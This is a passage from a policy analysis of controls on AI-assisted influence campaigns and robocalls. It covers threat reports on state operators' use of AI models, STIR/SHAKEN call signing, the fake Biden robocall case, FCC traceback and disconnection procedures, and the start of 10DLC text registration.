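That experiment was narrow. All the replies were in English, with a target of about 300 characters, and one of the four models being tested scored them, with no human raters. The experiment did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone, though the paper cites separate work in which a small, specially trained open model matched or beat GPT-4o at persuasion in several settings. It is fair to conclude that a local model can write short English posts for a network of fake accounts. Running a campaign in 20 languages, or building the software behind one, is harder for a model.

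State operators already use local models. According to Axios, OpenAI read Chinese police reports that described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own systems. But the person who wrote those reports still used ChatGPT to polish them. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* observed in 2025 that no confirmed state actor had run a significant operation on a hosted model, and explained this by the risk of exposure. Anthropic's 2026 cases include operations that it attributes to Russian, Iranian and Emirati state interests. These groups had open-weight models available and accepted the risk anyway, which suggests that hosted models were better or at least more convenient. Losing access must hinder them, even if it doesn't stop them.

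The French agency's thousands of barely read articles support the view that distribution is the limiting step. So does OpenAI's finding, reported by NPR, that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. *IO Factory*, which simulates up to 100,000 artificial users, illustrates this view but can't test it, because the platform's control over who sees a post is built into the simulation.

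Daepp and colleagues concluded that social context and fear of legal trouble or damage to reputation did more to restrain political deepfakes than limited distribution did. These restraints work on a local consultant with a reputation to protect, but they have little effect on a foreign operator, who gains most from AI's help with languages and with rewording messages to avoid detection.

AI can also help operators distribute their messages. The Malaysian platform used Claude to build software that made new accounts look established before using them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes requests for code to automate logins across several social media platforms. The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report placed almost 100 articles in small outlets around the world under seven invented bylines, which gave it an audience it could not have reached by posting more often.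 Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for such an operation a few years ago.

Even if all four premises were true, they would not prove that delivery controls work. A carrier that sees a text about an election has no more information about the sender's intent than the model that wrote it. The carrier's advantage is that it can see the volume and route of messages, which helps against a million identical texts but would not have helped in a case involving one fake email address and a few schools in Peru.

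### What early sight of a campaign is worth

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts that many defences belong outside the model but objects to ruling out either location in advance. For mass messaging, the best reason to keep controls at the model layer is that an AI company may see a campaign before it launches, while the operators are choosing targets, inventing staff and drafting material. A social platform usually discovers the campaign once its posts are circulating. Anthropic describes seeing campaigns "while the operation is still being built", and says that it loses sight of them once they go live.

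AI companies can help the phone networks and platforms that deliver messages by uncovering links between accounts and websites. In the French case, Anthropic connected about 70 apparently independent news sites to a single operator and published a sample of their web addresses and matching X accounts. A platform looking at any one of those accounts would have had much less reason to suspect it. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with some AI-written posts and uncovered a website, a network of Telegram channels and a fake institution, most of which its models had not helped to make. If OpenAI's model had simply refused to write the posts, the company might have learned less.

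Refusals probably work better against people who have no organisation behind them. Someone who wants to smear a local candidate but has never installed an AI model may give up after a firm refusal. Threat reports can't show how often this happens, because people who give up don't appear in them. Refusals also help only when the request is recognisably harmful, so someone who asks for 50 cheerful posts about electricity prices will usually get them.

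The warnings that AI companies pass on are most useful to social media platforms. None of the nine campaigns Anthropic described relied on robocalls or bulk texts, and the details it published consist mainly of websites, social media accounts and the servers behind them. A phone carrier would need the numbers a campaign planned to use or the name of the provider that sold them, and the people running a campaign have little reason to mention either when they ask a model to write the script.

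## Authenticating caller ID, and how a fake Biden call passed

A caller with the right equipment can make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen. Spoofing means displaying a number that the caller has no right to use. A phone company can't prevent it by requiring the displayed number to match the line, because some mismatches are legitimate. For instance, a business may want all its outgoing calls to show its main number.

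The US remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards by which phone companies digitally sign calls to vouch for the caller's number. The TRACED Act of 2019 required phone companies to adopt the system, and they have been deploying it for about five years (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*).

### How a phone company signs a call

Suppose a clinic rings a patient. If every company on the route uses modern internet-based equipment, the process has five steps:

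1. The clinic's phone company, the originating provider, decides how much it knows about the clinic and its right to use the number. It records this as a grade of A, B or C, which the standards call an attestation.
2. The company writes a short record containing the clinic's number, the patient's number, the time and the grade. It signs the record with a private key, a secret code that only the company should hold.
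3. It attaches the signed record to the message that sets up the call, along with the web address of its certificate. The certificate names the company and contains a public key that matches the private one.
4. Intermediate providers pass the record along with the call.
5. The patient's carrier fetches the certificate and checks the signature with the public key. If the check succeeds, the carrier knows which company signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.

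The time and the patient's number make it hard for a robocaller to copy a valid signature onto other calls.

The FCC's 2026 proposals set out what each grade means under the current standards:

| Grade | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A, or full | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number |
| B, or partial | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the customer's right to the number |
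| C, or gateway | It can't meet the conditions for A or B, often because the call came from another company or from abroad |

A caller can receive a low grade without faking its number. A business that gets its numbers from one company and places its calls through another often receives a B, because the second company has no record of who owns the numbers. Convo, which relays calls between sign-language users and hearing people, told the FCC that its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C.

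A high grade is only as reliable as the company's checks, because the technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number. A company that accepts a customer's promise will send the call with the same A as one that demands proof.

Even a correct A verifies very little about a call. The system can help expose a faked number but does not identify the caller, according to the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025). It also does not check what the caller says, since the phone company signs the call before anyone speaks. A campaign that rents its own phone numbers can play a cloned voice to every voter in a state, and its phone company can correctly give each call an A.

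### Who issues and revokes certificates

Three kinds of organisation decide who may sign. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, an industry-run body, sets the policies. A contractor, iconectiv, applies them and gives approved phone companies a token as proof of membership. The phone company presents its token to one of the certification authorities (there were 11 in April 2026) and receives the certificates it needs for signing. Certificates expire, so the company has to keep presenting a valid token.

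To get a token, a phone company needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC complains that none of this establishes whether the applicant is a legitimate business. The fee is not much of a barrier either, since the smallest companies will pay $450 for 2026, according to the governance authority's report, STI-GA (2026). This fee is part of the price of an identity in the cost formula for delivered messages, and it adds less than a hundredth of a cent per call for a company carrying ten million calls a year.

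Losing a token should be the main penalty for signing falsely, because a company without one can't renew its certificates. In practice, the authority mostly revokes tokens for administrative reasons. STI-GA reports that in 2025, 99 companies lost their tokens for not paying fees and another 99 for not supplying revenue data. Sixty of these 198 later paid or sent the data and got their tokens back. Only seven companies faced revocation because the FCC had deleted them from the robocall database.

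The authority told the FCC that it has not permanently revoked any token on its own initiative except over fees or missing data. It has also acted after FCC enforcement. When it approached companies about complaints of false grades, they fixed the problem and kept or regained their tokens. A phone company can therefore give out A grades carelessly until someone complains, then correct itself with little penalty.

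Many of the companies that deal directly with callers never sign calls. More than 1,900 companies were taking part in the system at the end of 2025, while the robocall database held nearly 11,000 filings a few months later. Resellers, which sell phone service without controlling the equipment that puts calls onto the network, account for part of the gap. The rules exempt them, so the wholesaler behind them signs instead. The wholesaler knows the reseller but may know nothing about the person making the call.

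More than 550 companies became signers in 2025, most of them between June and September, as a new FCC rule approached. The rule, which took effect on September 18, lets companies hire someone else to do the technical work of signing but requires them to choose the grade themselves and use their own certificate. Before that, a company could have its calls signed with a contractor's certificate, and the recipient's carrier would see the contractor's name.

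### How many calls arrive with a signature

In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's carrier, the highest share in more than five years of monthly figures. The previous high was 54.3%, in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing and robocall-blocking software, and its figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use it, so they may not represent the whole country.

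According to figures that TransNexus gave the FCC, 49% of calls arrived with a signature in October 2024. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) put the share at 38.0%, even though the number of companies authorised to sign had grown fast in the meantime.

Older equipment explains much of this. Parts of the US phone network still use time-division multiplexing (TDM), which predates internet calling and sends call-setup information in a format that has no place for the signature. A single TDM link anywhere on the route removes the signature, even if the companies at both ends handle it correctly. A later company can sign the call again, but only with a C, because it did not originate the call. Another TDM link later in the route would remove that signature too.

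The largest carriers are much less affected, because they mostly exchange calls with each other over internet links. TNS, a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that 85% of calls between the seven largest carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones (TNS, 2026). The large carriers had already reached 85% in 2023 (TNS, 2024), so they have made no measurable progress since. A chart in the 2026 material shows that the 2025 figure covers only their mobile and landline calls. Just 35% of their internet phone calls were signed, which brings the total down to 79%.

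TransNexus believes that some phone companies deliberately route calls over TDM links, which remove signatures, to hide who signed the calls. A group of banking and debt-collection associations told the FCC that scammers' calls are deliberately routed this way. A fall in the share of signed calls can't prove this, because phone companies commonly choose the cheapest route, and calls also lose their signatures when that route includes a TDM link.

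A carrier learns little from a missing signature, since nearly half of all calls in TransNexus' data arrive without one. Robocallers don't seem to avoid signing. Prasad and colleagues found that 80% of unwanted calls in May 2024 were signed, which is higher than any share TransNexus has found among calls in general, although the two samples came from different networks. ZipDX, a call-tracing specialist, told the FCC that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of investigations into suspect calls.

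### Whether the grade is informative

On average, calls with lower attestation levels are more likely to be robocalls. In July 2026, TransNexus classed 1.7% of calls with A-level attestation as robocalls, compared with 5.2% of those with B and 8.7% of those with C.

That is still too weak a signal for blocking calls. Multiplying these rates by the share of calls in each grade gives the following picture for every 10,000 calls that arrived:

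| Grade | Calls | Robocalls | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,370 | 57 | 3,313 |
| B | 620 | 32 | 588 |
| C | 810 | 70 | 740 |

A carrier that blocked every call with a C would stop 70 robocalls and 740 other calls. It would also miss more than half of the signed robocalls, including the 57 with an A. That many robocalls have an A because so many calls of all kinds get one.

The table is approximate because the published figures don't add up. The three grades accounted for 48.0% of calls in July, but TransNexus reports that 54.3% were signed. In August the figures were 47.5% and 54.8%. TransNexus does not explain the difference. If most of the missing calls belong to one grade, the comparison between grades could change.

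The average also hides the companies that matter most. Each month TransNexus identifies the ten signing companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls. In July, these companies gave an A to 98.6% of the calls they signed, so an A from one of them is no evidence that the caller is honest.

In August the share of the top ten's calls with an A dropped to 71%, while 27% had a C, and TransNexus classed 69% of those C calls as robocalls. Different companies may have made the list. Companies may also have a motive to grade too low. ZipDX has told the FCC that some give high grades to make calls look trustworthy and others give low ones so that the calls attract less scrutiny.

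An outsider usually can't easily prove that an A is wrong, because they don't know what the signing company checked. Calls from numbers that nobody holds are easier to judge, since no customer can have a right to those numbers. In the first half of 2025, according to data that TNS gave the FCC, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while carriers outside the top tier gave an A to 57% of theirs. A company could have caught these calls by looking up the number.

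A study by the American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. This result is harder to interpret because only the As were necessarily false. A phone company that gives a B makes no claim about the caller's right to the number.

This pattern makes sense because phone companies grade their own customers' calls. Most large carriers know their customers and assign them their numbers, so ordinary calls legitimately get an A, which keeps the average robocall rate for that grade low. But a company also earns money from the calls it grades, and the cryptography doesn't prevent it from giving an A to a robocaller whose business it wants.

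A valid signature shows which company signed the call. ZipDX has urged carriers to judge calls by the signer's record, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, and TransNexus recommends the same. A carrier could then trust an A grade from a company whose calls rarely draw complaints and ignore one from any of the ten worst companies. This seems better than relying on the grade, although a new phone company has no record to judge.

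### The New Hampshire calls

On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The recording urged Democrats to save their vote for the November election, although voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November. Biden's name was not on the primary ballot, and his supporters were asking people to write it in. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping run the write-in campaign.

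Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the calls. He paid Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, $150 to make the recording with AI voice-cloning software. Kramer later said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

The calls reached the network through Life Corporation, a Texas company that handled automated calls, and its phone company, Lingo Telecom. Lingo was the originating provider, so it had to choose the grade. The FCC found that Lingo gave an A to 3,978 of the spoofed calls. New Hampshire's attorney general had estimated the total at between 5,000 and 25,000 calls.

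Lingo gave the calls an A-level attestation without checking whether anyone involved had a right to use Sullivan's number. It relied on its customer's general certification that the customer would have a verified association with the numbers on its calls. The customer made that promise about all future calls, before Lingo could know which numbers would appear.

Several other controls also failed to stop the calls:

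- The cloning software produced the recording. ElevenLabs, the company behind the software, suspended an account over it only after the calls had gone out.
- The recipients' carriers had a valid signature to check. Lingo really had signed the calls, so the cryptography worked properly and delivered a false statement intact.
- A do-not-originate list would not normally have included the number, because Sullivan used it for real calls.
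- A few thousand calls in a day is normal business for a company that makes automated calls, so the volume would not have stood out.

Correct grading might not have stopped the calls either. Lingo knew its customer but had not verified the number, so the calls deserved a B at best, and carriers deliver calls with that grade. About 95% of B-grade calls are not robocalls, according to TransNexus' July 2026 figures, and a carrier that blocked them all would cut off many businesses. A lower grade could have made a spam label more likely, but most of the calls would still have gone through.

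### What happened afterwards

The controls that worked took effect after voters had heard the message. The Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspect calls back from company to company, helped investigators identify Lingo as the originating provider. Lingo's customer was Life Corporation, which the attorney general named publicly on February 6, two weeks after the primary. Lingo cut off Life Corporation's service.

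Signing should make this kind of investigation easier, because the signature identifies the company that put the call onto the network. STI-GA lists faster traceback among the system's main benefits. Lingo's A-level attestation was false, but a signature made with Lingo's certificate still identified the right company.

In August 2024, Lingo settled with the FCC for $1 million and agreed to give an A only to calls from numbers it had supplied to the caller. The payment is about $250 for each of the 3,978 calls, far more than a phone company could earn by carrying them. A penalty of that size gives an established company good reason to check numbers, but it would matter less to a company that could close and reopen under another name.

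The FCC ruled in February 2024 that the existing law on artificial voices covers AI-generated ones, but it fined Kramer $6 million that September for spoofing. He would have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist, and the FCC would have had no spoofing case if he had shown his own number.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. His defence argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all charges. The charges fell under state election law, so the verdict did not cancel the federal fine.

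In this case, the phone network's controls did more to identify the companies involved than to protect voters. The delay in tracing calls might be acceptable for a scam that runs for months, because cutting off the phone company prevents later calls. But a campaign timed for the last weekend before an election can finish before anyone traces it.

### Proposals to tighten the grades

The TRACED Act requires the FCC to report to Congress every three years on how well the system works. The first report, in 2022, judged the system by how well it authenticates caller ID, according to comments to the FCC from two trade associations, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025). That test is generous because a system can authenticate every number correctly without changing how many robocalls people receive. For the second report, the FCC asked whether to use a different standard, such as the number of spoofed or illegal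 calls the system prevents, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025).

Of the thirteen organisations and individuals that sent comments, eight raised the problem of older links and five complained about undeserved As, by TransNexus' count. In its second report, published in 2025, the FCC acknowledged that companies were giving improper grades. It also warned that these grades affect call blocking and labelling, since a wrong grade can help a scammer's call get through or get an honest caller labelled as spam.

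In May 2026 the FCC proposed a set of changes, several of which address what went wrong at Lingo:

- It would write the three grades into its own rules, which would make false grading easier to punish.
- A company could give an A if it had assigned the number to the customer itself. A general promise from the customer, like the one that Lingo accepted, would not be enough.
- Resellers that deal directly with callers would have to choose the grade, and the wholesaler would sign the call with it.
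- Companies could not deliberately grade too high or too low, or sell better grades.
- Companies could not deliberately send a call over a TDM link when they were able to use a route that preserves the signature.
- Carriers would have to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over internet links, apart from emergency and other public safety calls.

For customers that get their numbers elsewhere, the FCC suggests a delegate certificate. The company that assigned the number would issue the certificate to the smaller phone company using that number, and the smaller company would show it to the originating provider as proof. The FCC is also asking whether ordinary businesses should be able to use these certificates. Under such a system, anyone seeking an A for a call from Sullivan's number would have needed a certificate that led back to her phone company.

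The FCC itself raises an obvious weakness in the reseller proposal. The wholesaler might have to sign a call with an A that the reseller chose, without knowing whether the caller had any right to the number. The reseller would know more about the caller than the wholesaler would, but might also have more reason to please the caller.

These were still proposals when the law firm DWT (2026) summarised them in June, and there was no sign by early December 2026 that the FCC had adopted them. Its robocall vote on November 19 was about access to phone numbers. The FCC tightened the requirements for internet phone companies and barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting US numbers directly, according to Mack's (2026) *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*.

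In the May document, the FCC asks whether stricter requirements would make an A trustworthy enough to forbid carriers from blocking calls that have one or labelling them as spam. Under such a rule, calls from schools, clinics and banks would get through more reliably. But the companies awarding the grades would still have a financial interest in the calls, and any robocaller who found a phone company as careless as Lingo would have a legal guarantee that their calls would be delivered.

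## Tracing illegal calls and cutting off the companies that carry them

Nearly half of calls reach the recipient's carrier without a signature, and even a signed call does not carry the name of the customer who placed it. Investigators therefore rely on traceback. They start with the company that delivered a suspect call and work backwards to the company that put it onto the network, which should know who paid for it.

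### How a traceback works

The phone industry runs the Industry Traceback Group under the FCC's oversight. The group traces a call in four steps:

1. It receives the details of a suspect call, such as the time and the two phone numbers. A carrier, an investigator or a honeypot may supply them.
2. It asks the recipient's carrier which company handed over the call.
3. It puts the same question to that company and continues upstream, one company at a time.
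4. It reaches the originating provider and tells it to investigate. If the customer claims that the calls were lawful, the provider must identify the customer and give the basis for the claim.

Each company has 24 hours to answer. This deadline once covered only gateway providers, but in 2023 the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* extended it to every domestic phone company. If a call passed through five companies and each took the full day, the trace would take five days. A signature from the originating provider can shorten the search. In July 2026 the FCC was still asking how long a typical traceback takes, and how much faster it would be if every company joined the group's automated system.

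The group can trace a call without judging whether its message is true. In one recent case, it told the phone company it was investigating because of evidence that recipients had not agreed to receive recorded messages. The same reason would justify tracing a political message in a cloned voice, if the caller sent it to mobile phones without consent. To refuse a request, an AI model has to recognise harmful content, which is much harder. But tracing begins only after someone notices a call and passes on its details.

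### The Robocall Mitigation Database

A company that wants to hand calls directly to a US phone company must file in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC opened the database in 2021 and gradually extended the filing requirement to every kind of phone company on a call's path. In its filing, the company identifies itself, describes its role and states whether it signs calls. It also provides a plan for keeping illegal calls off the network and promises to answer traceback requests. An officer declares under penalty of perjury that the information is true.

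The fines for a bad filing are small. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) gives the base fine as $10,000 for false information and $1,000 for failing to update a filing within ten business days. Removal from the database is much more serious, because other companies must then stop accepting calls directly from the removed company.

Phone companies must also know their customers and take reasonable steps to avoid accepting high volumes of illegal calls from upstream providers. The upstream rule lets each company choose its own methods, and the FCC believes that some skip even basic checks because they want the business.

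The FCC's May 2026 proposals would set minimum checks for phone companies to make on their upstream providers. Before signing or renewing a contract, a company would have to collect the provider's real business address, its owners' identity documents and any names it had used in the past three years, and ask whether another phone company had refused to serve it. The company would then have to verify the answers, monitor the provider's calls and act on signs of trouble. The proposals would also drop the words "high volume", so that a company could no longer excuse illegal calls because there were few of them.

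In September 2026, 49 state attorneys general also urged the FCC to make phone companies vet their business partners thoroughly (Porter, 2026, *Oregon AG Rayfield leads 49 attorneys general in fight against illegal robocalls*). But the FCC proposed waiting at least 12 months after publication before the rules take effect, then giving companies six more months to check their existing partners. Even if the FCC adopted the rules immediately, they would not take effect before late 2027.

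### How the FCC disconnects a company

The FCC has two procedures for disconnecting a phone company, which the FCC's *Initial Determination Order and Order to Show Cause* (2026) sets out.

| | Blocking order | Removal from the database |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reason | The company does not deal adequately with suspected illegal calls | Its filing is false or incomplete, or it has broken a promise in the filing |
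| Steps | Notice, initial order, final order | Notice, order to explain, removal |
| When others must stop accepting its calls | 30 days after the final order | Two business days after removal |

In March 2026, the FCC used both procedures against Belthrough, a phone company that had ignored the agency's notices. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026), the FCC reasoned that Belthrough's silence contradicted its sworn promise to help with investigations. The blocking order gave other companies 30 days to act, but the removal gave them only two business days. Belthrough cannot file again unless two FCC bureaus agree.

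Both procedures apply to calls that come directly from the offending company. If a middleman breaks the rules and takes that company's traffic, the companies further along see only the middleman, whose filing may be valid. Another traceback could expose the arrangement, but the calls would continue in the meantime.

The FCC has removed more than 1,400 filings since January 2025, but the number of removals is a poor measure of how many robocalls it stopped. Of these removals, 1,388 came in two batches in August 2025 and concerned filings that did not meet the rules. A company's filing can be defective or correct regardless of whether the company carries illegal calls. The FCC later reinstated some companies provisionally so that they could correct their filings.

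### A few companies carry most of the illegal calls

The best evidence that a few carriers account for most illegal calls comes from ZipDX, an audio-conferencing company that also monitors robocalls. In an analysis it filed with the FCC in December 2025, ZipDX attributed 80% of illegal calls to 25 carriers and 90% to 45. If all 45 were among the 10,872 companies in the database in April 2026, they made up about 0.4% of those listed.

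On these figures, a regulator could reach most illegal calls by watching a few dozen companies. A phone company has to stay connected to other phone companies, and each of them can refuse its calls. Nobody can cut off an open-weight AI model this way once people have downloaded it.

ZipDX's percentages apply to the calls it analysed, which may not represent the whole country. They also don't show whether a robocaller could replace one of the 25 carriers quickly, as email spammers did with web-domain registrars, or more slowly, as they did with banks.

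Suppose the 25 carriers handle 80 of every 100 illegal calls and the FCC disconnects all 25. If the callers give up, 20 calls remain. If they move three-quarters of the lost calls to other carriers, 60 return and the total falls by 20%. The benefit would be larger if robocallers needed weeks to find a new carrier, or if every carrier expected to be disconnected for accepting their calls.

### Why known offenders stay connected

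A phone company's bad reputation doesn't always stop others from carrying its traffic. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, told the FCC that repeated tracebacks had kept other phone companies informed of SK Teleco's role in scam calls. Those companies continued to carry its traffic even though they had the information that traceback is supposed to provide.

The FCC removed SK Teleco from the database on June 12, 2026, after the company failed to answer the agency's notice properly and ignored its initial order. Other companies then had to refuse SK Teleco's traffic. Before the removal, a company that refused the calls could lose revenue to a competitor that accepted them.

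Numeracle, a company that verifies the identity of business callers, told the FCC that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Intermediate carriers have the same incentive. If they drop an upstream provider, they lose income immediately, while the penalty for keeping it is uncertain and may come a year later. Rules that require better checks will work only if companies expect the FCC to punish them for ignoring what they find.

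Disconnected companies can also return under new names. The FCC is investigating whether people create filings in advance for phone companies that don't exist, which would let them resume calling under another name if the FCC removes the company they are using. Some foreign companies set up a nominal US office and declare themselves domestic to avoid scrutiny.

In July 2026 the FCC proposed several ways to prevent this. Its staff could hold a suspicious new filing before it appeared in the database. They could look for addresses, phone numbers, owners or filing consultants that also appear in the records of removed companies, or for robocall plans that unrelated companies seem to have copied from one another. These checks would catch careless operators, but a more careful one could use a new address, another person's name and a fresh plan, which AI makes easier to write.

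The FCC is also considering whether to require a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a certain sum if the company does not. The requirement would be meant partly to make fines easier to collect, since a company with few assets can close before it pays. A bank would also investigate the company before issuing the letter, and anyone returning under a new name would need another one.

A letter of credit would raise the price of an identity in the cost formula for delivered messages. If the FCC collected $50,000 from a company that had carried ten million robocalls, the penalty would be half a cent per call. That could make cheap traffic unprofitable, but it would hardly matter to a government paying for a few thousand calls before an election. The FCC has not proposed an amount, and it is asking whether to exempt companies with three years in business.

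### Enforcement in October and November 2026

The case against Digital Solutions, a phone company with an address in Denver, shows how slowly the blocking procedure can move.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 6 to July 8, 2025 | Digital Solutions originates 51 suspect calls that the FCC later identifies |
| April 2, 2026 | The FCC sends a notice and allows 14 days for a report |
| May 5, 2026 | The company replies briefly by email, without the required report |
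| June 29, 2026 | The FCC issues its initial order and allows another 14 days |
| Early October 2026 | The FCC orders other companies to block its traffic |

All 51 calls played recorded messages to mobile phones, apparently without the recipients' consent. In 19 of them, someone claiming to be from a loan processing team told people they qualified for financial relief. Digital Solutions admitted to the Industry Traceback Group that it had originated the calls, and it attributed them all to three customers.

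In its May email, the company said it had dropped those customers long ago and had seen no such calls since August 12, 2025. It didn't provide the results of an investigation or explain how it would block similar calls. It had also told the FCC that it signed all its internet-based calls, although traceback records from August 2025 listed ten that it hadn't signed.

Keith (2026) reported in *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* that the FCC's blocking order came about 17 months after the first of these calls. If the company's account was true, the calls had stopped more than a year before the order, and the three customers could have been using another phone company for most of that time. The order may deter other companies from giving the FCC vague answers, but it came too late to protect the people who received the calls.

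The FCC has a simpler case against companies that ignore traceback requests, because it does not need to prove that the calls were illegal. On November 13 it removed eight companies from the database for ignoring several requests each and gave the rest of the industry two days to block them, according to *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026). The companies included Quantum Link VOIP, Alpha Stream and Globe Tech Solutions. Penalizing companies for not responding still doesn't stop those that learn about illegal calls and continue carrying them, as SK Teleco's partners did.

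The FCC followed the same database procedure in other removals that autumn. On September 2 it removed 14 companies that had not corrected their filings. On October 16 it removed Mexico IP Phone and again gave other companies two days to block its calls, according to *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (D'Attaray, 2026).

Robocallers use many phone numbers so that blocking one doesn't stop their calls. In December 2025, the FCC tried to limit their supply of numbers by requiring every internet phone company with direct access to US numbers to certify that it follows the robocall rules, including older companies that had been exempt (FCC, 2025). The November 19 ban on Chinese companies' direct access to numbers was meant to prevent espionage as well as scam calls, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026).

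A ban on direct access cuts off only one source of numbers. Internet phone companies can also get them through resellers, sometimes several levels removed from the company that first received the numbers. A campaign can therefore get American numbers without a Chinese phone company supplying them. The FCC acknowledges that this reselling system helps robocallers, and that an internet phone company can carry US calls without direct access to numbers.

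On November 9, 49 attorneys general asked the FCC to strengthen the database. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) lists their proposals, which would require:

- The FCC to check each filing before the company can send calls.
- Companies to disclose related businesses, their sources of phone numbers and the evidence for any claim to be based in the US.
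- Companies to show that they are solvent and to certify that they will answer traceback requests within 24 hours.
- Companies under an FCC order to warn their customers and the phone companies that take their calls.
- The FCC to publish old filings, including those of companies it has removed.

Checking filings in advance would do the most to stop companies from returning under new names, because it would delay every attempt. Publishing old filings would help phone companies recognise a returning owner. But the FCC would need enough staff to examine more than 11,000 filings. Neither measure would have changed the behaviour of companies that already knew about SK Teleco.

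The attorneys general also have their own campaign, Operation Robocall Roundup, which began in 2025 with warning letters to 37 smaller phone companies. In late October 2026 the FCC ordered six of those companies to fix their robocall controls or risk disconnection. The states have since turned to four of the country's largest intermediate providers. These may be better targets, because a small robocall company needs a larger one to carry its calls across the country, and because large providers can't easily close and reopen under another name.

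### Whether robocalls have fallen

Robocall complaints to the FCC fell from a record 333,146 in 2018 to 135,268 in 2023, then rose 18% to 159,804 in 2024, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*. The 2024 total was still 52% lower than in 2018.

The magazine credits the FCC's enforcement, but the timing gives little support for this, because the mass removals from the database came in 2025, after the period these figures cover. The magazine's five-year totals are also hard to reconcile with its annual ones. It reports 1,351,317 complaints for 2019 to 2023 and 906,622 for 2020 to 2024. Both totals can be right only if there were about 604,000 complaints in 2019, far more than in 2018, supposedly the record year.

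Other measures disagree about the trend:

| Measure | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Complaints to the FCC | Down 52% from 2018 to 2024 |
| Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission | Almost no trend over five years |
| Calls to a honeypot | Down 25% to 50% over the same five years |
| Estimated national total | A record 5.5 billion in October 2022 |

The middle two rows come from the study by Prasad and colleagues, and the last from *Spoofing Against Spoofing*. The table's figures can all be accurate because they count different things. Companies such as YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimate national totals from the calls their users receive. These totals can include wanted calls, such as reminders from pharmacies and schools. A honeypot's phone numbers belong to no real person, so they receive few wanted calls, but they may also miss calls from scammers who buy lists of real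 customers.

Complaint counts can change even when the number of robocalls doesn't. If a carrier labels a call "scam likely" and the recipient ignores it, the robocaller has still made the call, but the recipient is less likely to complain. Complaints can also fall because people have given up on reporting, or rise after publicity about a scam. The two agencies run separate complaint systems, so a change in how people find or use one of them can alter its count.

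Some kinds of unwanted calls likely became less common, judging by the honeypot data, but there is no good evidence that traceback or disconnection caused the decline. A better test would track illegal calls from a group of companies before and after the FCC disconnected those companies, and check whether the same recordings soon appeared through other carriers. ZipDX and the Industry Traceback Group probably have much of the information needed.

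### Blocking foreign calls that show domestic numbers

Regulators in Britain and Australia also try to reduce spoofing by expecting phone companies to block many calls that arrive from abroad but display a domestic number. Overseas scammers often want a local number because people are more likely to answer it.

The gateway carrier can apply this control before the phone rings. It needs only the call's route and the displayed number, so it doesn't have to trace the call or trust another company's signature. It must make exceptions for legitimate calls, such as those from a British traveller phoning home from Spain on a mobile, or from a business that displays its domestic number while using a call centre abroad. Each exception a country allows gives callers another kind of legitimate call to imitate.

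Border blocking works much earlier than traceback but covers fewer calls. It could have stopped a foreign caller from displaying a New Hampshire number in 2024, but it would not have affected the fake Biden calls, which entered the network through a company in Texas. It also can't stop callers who display a foreign number or buy service from a careless domestic phone company. A fall in spoofed calls at the border would overstate the benefit if the same scammers moved to domestic carriers.

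The US would find it especially hard to rely on this control, because some foreign phone companies already pose as American ones. In March 2026 the FCC asked for comments on another approach, using bonds or fees to make illegal calls from abroad less profitable. That might discourage scammers, who need to earn back what each call costs. A foreign influence campaign could pay the fee, but it would still need a phone company willing to connect its calls.

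## Registering text senders and filtering their messages

A signature on a phone call identifies the phone company that vouched for the call, but not the customer who placed it. For bulk texts, US carriers use a system called 10DLC ("10-digit long code"), which requires an organisation to register who it is and why it is texting before it can send from an ordinary ten-digit number. Carriers also filter the messages, because a registered sender can still send texts that don't match the purpose it registered.

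### How 10DLC registration works

The requirement covers anyone who uses software to text US phones from a ten-digit number, according to Twilio's *A2P 10DLC Brand Registration*. Twilio is a text gateway, and it forwards its customers' registrations to the carriers' system. The process has five steps:

1. The organisation gives the gateway its legal name, tax number, address and website. The gateway passes them to The Campaign Registry, the company that keeps the register.
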